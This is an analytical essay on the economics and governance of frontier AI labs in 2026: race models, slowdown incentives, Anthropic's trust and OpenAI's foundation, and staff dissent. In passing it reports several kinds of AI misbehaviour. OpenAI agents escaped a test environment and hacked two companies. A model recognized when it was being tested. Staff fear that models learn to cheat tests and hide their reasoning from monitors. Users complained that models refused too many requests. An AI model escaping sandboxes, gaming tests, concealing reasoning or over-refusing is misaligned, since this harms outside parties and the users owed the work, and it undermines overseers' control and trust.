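Suppose two labs each have $17 billion in revenue this quarter and expect $25 billion next quarter. Half of the growth comes from businesses that are only starting to use existing models, so that half would continue without new models. If one lab slows down alone, it loses all of its growth and a tenth of its current revenue. The other lab gains about half of what the first one loses.

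| | Lab B carries on | Lab B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A carries on** | A earns $25 billion, B earns $25 billion | A earns $30 billion, B earns $15 billion |
| **Lab A slows down** | A earns $15 billion, B earns $30 billion | A earns $21 billion, B earns $21 billion |

Slowing down costs a lab $4 billion if the other lab does the same and $10 billion if it doesn't. Either way, each lab earns more by carrying on.

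The labs may also value the extra safety. Assume that only a joint slowdown makes AI much safer. There are then three possibilities:

- If each lab thinks the extra safety is worth less than $4 billion to it, neither wants to slow down.
- If it is worth between $4 billion and $9 billion, both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The labs would need a rule that someone else enforces.
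- If it is worth more than $9 billion, each lab wants to slow down as long as the other does. They mainly need proof that the other is complying.

Anthropic's public position fits the last case. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. No other lab has taken this up, so Anthropic has not had to act on the promise so far.

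Labs could also recover some of the money by using research chips to serve customers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly propose that, if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, governments encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

Anthropic spent about $3 billion a quarter on research compute in the first half of 2026. If it had moved a fifth of that, $0.6 billion, to serving paying customers and earned $2.75 per dollar, half the usual return, it would have brought in about $1.6 billion. That would cover half of the roughly $3.2 billion, after partner fees and marketing, that a joint slowdown costs each lab in the two-lab example. This works only while customers are waiting for capacity, and prices would fall if every lab did it at once. Still, a take-or-pay contract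 makes a lab pay for chips even if they sit idle, but leaves it free to use them for something other than building a stronger model.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model:

1. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ.
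2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus s. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing.
4. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. The number e measures "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

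When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (n × e), capped at 1 (full safety). With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so its precautions are less likely to matter and it has less reason to take them. If enmity falls to 0.25, the five teams choose 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

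Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With five teams and e = 0.5, the risk rises from 60% to about 72% if each team knows its own capability, and to about 67% if every team knows every team's capability. A team that knows it is behind takes risks to catch up, and the leader then takes more risks to stay ahead.

The model contains no contracts or debts, but large commitments plausibly raise e, since a lab that owes $900 billion loses much more by falling behind. The model also omits several things that could make real labs safer. It has a single race with one winner, while real labs release a new model every few months and the second-best can still earn billions. Repeated competition makes cooperation easier because a lab can respond when a rival breaks a promise. The model also has no government and no customers who prefer safe products.

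Later work suggests that the effect of money depends on the conditions of the race. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), studied a race with many rounds. When a team could win quickly, teams that ignored safety came out ahead and regulation helped. In slower races, regulating every case could do harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing labs that divide their spending between safety and performance. Among similar labs, more expensive compute improved safety only if performance grew faster than safety as labs spent more. Giving money to a lab that was only slightly more careful than its rivals often made the outcome less safe. These results are all theoretical, and nobody has measured the quantities they depend on.

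### What have the labs held back?

Both companies have accepted some delays. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks, but links the pause to the hacking ability of a new model, Astra. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model in September but initially limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

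On 28 September OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's revenue then stalled for two months, partly because GPT-6.2 got a cool reception and probably also because there was no October release. This is the closest real example of a delay coinciding with flat revenue.

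Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, but it was also short of compute at the time, and keeping a large model from most customers would have saved capacity. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training another powerful model because of security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). In August it said it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because its staff were using Model 2 heavily and the company described it as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

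Other decisions suggest the opposite. Ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said the call was about future models that could fully automate AI research. The release didn't break a promise, since Amodei's essay says that pacing would not mean halting training, but it shows how little the call restricts Anthropic today.

In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR in, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, according to 80,000 Hours. About half the time, Astra recognized that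 it was being tested.

Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA. This explanation is plausible, since a newly listed company faces quarterly results and impatient shareholders, which could make it harder to hold back a model.

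OpenAI's finances may also explain why it delayed its listing. A prospectus would have let investors compare its large losses with Anthropic's better results. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. But the delay kept OpenAI from raising money on the public market. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from its listing, while OpenAI has struggled to raise $20 billion privately.

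The explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell which mattered most. Postponing a listing doesn't slow research. OpenAI kept its spending plans and continued to seek private funding for them.

### How much computing goes to safety?

In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for the part of that research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described both figures as shares of Anthropic's computing resources, which is too broad because they leave out the computing that serves customers.

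Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true share for safety may be higher. One week is also a small sample, and a share of compute doesn't measure how useful the work was or how many people did it. Some safety research needs little compute.

If safety's 6% share held all year, it would come to about $700 million of Anthropic's $12 billion of research compute. Doubling it would cost another $700 million, less than 1% of run-rate revenue. Anthropic can easily afford that, but it has been short of chips, so it would have to take them from other work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. It doesn't say which way, but this suggests that competition affects how it divides its compute.

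A lab may not deliver the share of compute it promises to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team broke up in 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received that much.

### What do the labs' own staff fear?

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees' two main worries were that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted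 the companies to stop training new models.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for one story, but the two companies employ many thousands of people, and those with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. The fear about profits is a prediction about what executives will do, so it is weaker evidence than the accounts of how the models behaved in tests. Keeping a model internal would remove only part of the danger, as Anthropic pointed out. A lab could still use the model to speed up its own research.

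Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price that day. Nine days later they reached a record, so any effect the report had on investors was brief.

### Does caution pay?

The strongest counter-argument is that customers want models they can trust. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files or payments will pay more for one that does what it is told. Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward safe and reliable systems, according to Dagens PS. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practices also spread through hiring. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

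Holding back a model can also attract customers, and claims that a model is too dangerous to release are good advertising. Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. The company's revenue grew 144% in the following quarter, so the decision didn't stop its growth.

But customers notice some kinds of unsafe behaviour far more than others. They quickly find out if an agent deletes their files, but not if it hides its reasoning from the lab's monitors. They can also dislike caution. In September Anthropic updated its models partly because users had complained that the models refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety work was resource-intensive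 and its financial return unclear.

Having money also makes it easier to slow down. A lab with $250 billion can afford to miss a quarter's growth, pay for outside evaluators and hire more safety researchers, unlike one that is running out of cash. Investors who expect fast growth have therefore also given Anthropic the means to slow down, and whether it does so depends partly on who can overrule its managers.

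### Are the commitments the cause?

Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026 while its research sped up, but that doesn't show that the commitments caused the speedup. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research led by Claude rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, so better tools may explain much of the acceleration. The speedup may also have led to the commitments, because labs sign large contracts when they expect to move fast.

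OpenAI doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, because it held back more releases than Anthropic between July and October despite having much weaker finances. It had also just had the more serious security incident, which may have mattered more than its finances. Google funds at least part of its AI research from older businesses and still competes for the same customers, which suggests that rivalry alone can keep a company from slowing down.

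People inside the labs give several motives. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei says a leading lab can pull others towards safer practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A lab that believed these arguments would behave much like one that cared only about revenue. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic dropped a binding commitment as its valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion, but concedes that intentions can't be inferred from a timeline.

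The commitments probably make a long pause harder, especially for OpenAI, but have much less effect on delays of a few weeks. No lab has yet tried a long pause, so there is no direct evidence.

### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a promise by several labs to delay better models could count as such an agreement. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter labs even from testing models together or sharing safety information. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Ghaffary, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump dismissed the risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

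Critics doubt the motive behind Amodei's call to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush newcomers and protect Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

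The two-lab example supports the critics' concern. A joint slowdown would cost each lab $4 billion at current prices, but if weaker competition let both raise prices by about a fifth without losing customers, the labs would lose nothing and customers would pay more for older models. A safety agreement could reduce this risk by limiting only the training of the most powerful models and leaving the labs free to compete on price.

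On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Under US law, similar public statements don't prove an agreement by themselves, so the subscribers must show that the companies actually agreed. The labs' continued releases will make that harder. But even a weak lawsuit may discourage executives from talking to each other.

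An agreement among American labs would also leave out China. If Chinese labs kept improving at the same rate, an American pause of more than about four months would erase the average American lead, though Chinese labs might also slow down if they had fewer new models to learn from. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". In November he instead proposed laws that would set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

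Any limit also needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training and proposed them as a common measure. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but objects that the measure leaves out everything a model learns in later training and is hard to compare between labs. In the Armstrong model, publishing such figures without an agreement could make the race riskier, because each lab would know how far behind it was.

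Evaluators who work inside the labs could see more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has fallen short, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's November report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster.

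## Who can overrule the commercial pressure?

Anthropic decided which parts of METR's report the public could read, and most other checks on the labs also depend on people who work for them or have a financial stake in them. Directors, trustees, founders, suppliers, shareholders and staff each have some power to put safety or the company's mission ahead of revenue, but few have used it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

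Anthropic has five classes of shares, and control depends mostly on two shares that carry votes but no claim on profits.

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it votes, so any four founders can control the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, Financial Express reported, which brings the seven to about 61%. If the founders can't agree, the share follows the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

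The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share and elects directors to the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust started in 2023 with one of five board seats and gained more as time passed and Anthropic raised money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

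The trust freely elects only three of the seven directors, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, though most accounts, including Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), now give it four seats. Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic says on the cover of its filing that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a board majority, which leaves room for this exception.

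Suppose a new model did badly in safety tests and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release it anyway. These powers would work as follows:

1. The trustees couldn't block the release themselves. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.
2. The board could order a delay, if the question reached it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board.
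3. If the trust's three directors voted for a delay and the other three voted against, the seventh director would decide.
4. If Amodei ignored the board, it could dismiss him. The trust has no direct power to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.
5. If the founders wanted to fight back, they could overrule the trust with the support of the employees, according to Mowshowitz. Staff other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on a few specified matters.

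While the founders stay, the trust can outvote them only if the seventh director agrees with it. If enough of them leave, the Class F share lapses and the trust becomes the strongest body in the company.

So far the trust has mainly used its power to appoint directors, such as the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, but it was slow to do so this year. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For those five months the board had three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive break most ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. During that time Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing and Amodei called for a slower pace.

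The trust also depends on who its members are. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Frazier called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

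The directors the trustees appoint can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Hastings has 9,410 shares as RSUs, worth about $1.1 million on 3 December. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, according to Financial Express.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

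The law requires directors to weigh the public purpose but doesn't require them to put it first. Courts accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh the public purpose, not customers or people harmed by a model.

In practice this protects cautious directors more than it restrains ambitious ones. A shareholder who sued Anthropic's board over revenue lost by delaying a model for safety reasons would have a weak case, and so would one who sued because the board released a risky model. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit became expensive, according to Head Topics.

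A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had done so in 2024, while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and that non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

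On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, because no founder or committee of the business can veto the foundation's choice of directors. But many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest. If it still held 26%, its stake would be worth $325 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, though the company has sold many new shares since.

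Two people hold roles meant partly to reduce this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

At OpenAI, an internal group ordinarily assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change that decision. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor safety results, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee was involved.

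### What happened when a board said no

The OpenAI board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive, and it has done so once. On 17 November 2023 it removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors also pressed the board. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

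Fortune says the board acted partly over safety concerns, as reports at the time suggested. An independent review later attributed its decision to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, Stokel-Walker reports. OpenAI's new board commissioned that review, but the old board's statement didn't mention safety either. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what happens when directors block a dangerous model, but much better evidence of how effective their legal power is when staff side with the chief executive.

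OpenAI's board had complete legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than Anthropic's trust has now. It lost the dispute because OpenAI's staff could get jobs elsewhere. Many of them also had money at stake, since the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an older precedent. Unilever bought it in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states then sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever, according to Fortune. Unilever couldn't easily remove the independent directors, but in 2022 it got around them by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

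### One founder in control

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders because his shares carry extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names him and Evan Spiegel of Snap as earlier examples of the arrangement Anthropic wanted. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, while Anthropic's spreads it among seven people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

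Founder control removes most of the pressure that shareholders can apply. Zuckerberg or Musk could stop an AI project and no investor could vote them out, but they can also ignore investors who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a separate body that elects directors, like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so restraint at each company depends on one person's judgement.

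Control by seven founders is safer in one way, because four of them could outvote Dario Amodei. But he would presumably lose such a vote only if people who left OpenAI with him in 2020 voted against him.

### Suppliers with stakes but few votes

Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon can't use its stake to elect a director or to support or oppose a slowdown. The shares become ordinary Class A stock if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. Microsoft can't choose OpenAI's directors either, because that right belongs to OpenAI's foundation.

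Suppliers can also influence a lab without a vote on its board. In 2023 Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its offer to hire Altman and his colleagues made the staff's threat to leave credible.

Anthropic's suppliers could apply pressure more quietly. SpaceX will soon be able to take back the computing it rents to Anthropic, and like Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it offers models that compete with Claude. A supplier in this position might slow a lab down for commercial reasons rather than safety. The funding conditions that are public discourage Anthropic from slowing down, because holding back a model could make it miss the revenue targets in its deals with Google and Broadcom.

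Suppliers also depend on the labs, which limits the pressure they can apply. Amazon would damage its own investment and cloud sales if it cut off Anthropic. Amazon probably has the most influence when Anthropic needs more capacity than it has reserved, as it did this year.

### What changes when a lab is listed?

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. The company warns that holders of Class A shares generally can't change the outcome of a vote or an election of directors. Investors accepted this, as they have at other companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't show that founder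 control helps, because the most promising companies can demand it.

As a "controlled company", Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's usual rules, so its founders can run its nominating committee. Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, and only those directors may choose new board members or set executives' pay.

In one respect, the listing makes it easier to hold Anthropic to its mission. To sue an unlisted public benefit corporation over its balancing duty, shareholders need 2% of the shares, which would be about $32 billion of Anthropic stock at the 3 December price. In a listed company they need only $2 million of stock, or about 16,500 Anthropic shares, which a charity or a group of employees could easily own. The same threshold applies to investors who think the company is too cautious.

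Most of the pressure from a listing will come through the share price, which investors can lower by selling, without a vote. A lower price reduces the value of staff pay and means future share sales raise less money. Anthropic told investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, according to NDTV Profit. That warning would help the company defend a costly delay in court, but it wouldn't stop investors from selling.

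### Does owning stock keep staff quiet?

Staff know more about a lab's safety problems than outsiders do, and they can warn colleagues, the press or regulators. But they stand to lose more than most whistleblowers. Anthropic's unvested RSUs were worth about $125 billion on 3 December, an average of $23.5 million per employee.

A researcher with $8 million of stock that vests evenly over four years would keep $2 million and give up $6 million if she resigned or lost her job after one year. If she stayed and warned the public, and the share price dropped by 10%, her vested stock would lose only $200,000. Any financial pressure on her to stay quiet could therefore come mostly from her unvested stock.

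Research on accounting fraud gives some support to this worry. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies accused of misstating their accounts had granted more stock options to ordinary staff during the alleged misstatement. Those that granted more options were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. Money can also encourage people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and 14% elsewhere. Neither study covers AI labs, and AI safety warnings often concern risks that do not yet involve a broken law, so no reward would be available.

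In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the stock at risk made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and removed the terms. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested stock.

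Anthropic's severance agreements had a similar clause, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post alleges that Anthropic also made staff keep the clause secret and dropped it only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder had said publicly that the agreements were ambiguous, which the post calls "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who said the ban was explicit. The clause came with severance pay, so it probably gave Anthropic less power over departing staff than a threat to stock they had already earned.

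### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Several people have left the labs over safety this autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

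On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026):

- **OpenAI** said there had been a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.
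- **The researchers** reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders haven't seen the investigation or the messages. A company can reasonably have rules about what its staff tell an evaluator, but an evaluator learns little if the people who work with it can lose their jobs over a misjudged message. The three also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which would matter even if OpenAI had followed its rules.

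Fear hasn't silenced everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and kept working there. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios about the dangers of unreleased models, but anonymously. Stock may do more to discourage researchers from speaking under their own names than to stop them from leaving, since Anthropic seems to have lost a substantial share of its researchers in the past year.

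### Wealth that frees people, and wealth that pays for safety

Cash can make dissent easier. An employee who sold $2 million of shares in a tender offer can resign on principle without worrying about the rent, and can afford a lawyer. OpenAI's share sales and Anthropic's listing have put many more people in this position. A researcher hired this year is in a much weaker position because most of her stock is unvested.

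The same wealth could pay for safety work outside the labs. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the 3 December price, that would be about $160 billion. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $100 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' donations.

Even a small part of this would be a huge amount for AI safety research, but the money has weaknesses as a check on Anthropic. Donors decide when to give and to whom, and may prefer other causes, such as global health. Charities that hold Anthropic shares, or hope to receive some, gain when the company grows and may hesitate to criticise it.

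The founders also give up little control when they donate stock. Lichtenberg notes that each can keep a say over the Class F share after giving away 98% of their stock. Donors also keep the votes on some donated shares. Dario Amodei holds the voting rights to 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

### Which checks has anyone used?

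| Check | Has anyone used it? | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismissing the chief executive | Yes, in 2023, and it failed within four days | Staff and investors |
| OpenAI's safety committee halting a release | Not publicly | OpenAI's staff, who run the tests |
| Anthropic's trust electing a board majority | Partly: it has appointed directors | The founders, for the seventh seat |
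| Shareholders suing over the public purpose | No known case at Anthropic | Investors who put the mission first |
| Founders choosing caution over revenue | Yes, in delays of weeks or months | The founders themselves |
| Staff resigning or speaking out | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 | People with stock to lose |
| State attorneys general | Yes, in 2025, at OpenAI | Information from the company |

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only public officials on this list. OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure because charity law protects a non-profit's assets. They used that power to get the foundation more control than earlier proposals had offered, and the safety committee's power to halt a release comes from the California agreement. Aprill thinks the result protects the public better than those proposals would have, but cautions that OpenAI has to publish so little that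 it is hard to judge how well the company is governed.

No charity has ever controlled Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, so they aren't subject to similar power from attorneys general, who can still enforce ordinary state laws. Those laws don't let attorneys general decide who chooses a lab's directors.
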